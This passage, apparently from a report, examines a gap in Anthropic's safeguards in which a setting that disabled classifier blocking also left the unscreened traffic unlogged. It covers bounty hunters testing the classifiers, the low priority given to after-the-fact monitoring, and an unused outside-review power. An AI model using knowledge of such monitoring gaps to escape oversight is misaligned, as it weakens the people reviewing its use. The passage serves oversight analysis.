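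Several of the safeguards in the February report could not have helped with the gap. The bounty hunters attacked classifiers that were switched on. Monitoring after the fact, which Anthropic had given a low priority because the results were hard to act on, would have received none of the flagged traffic. METR was reviewing another section. The trust that helps govern Anthropic gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports in late April, around the time the gap closed, and had not used it by August.

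A setting that turns off blocking should leave logging on, because a reviewer most needs the records of people whose requests go unscreened. This would have made Anthropic's review easier. Anthropic could examine the 133 million exchanges only because it still had the raw transcripts.
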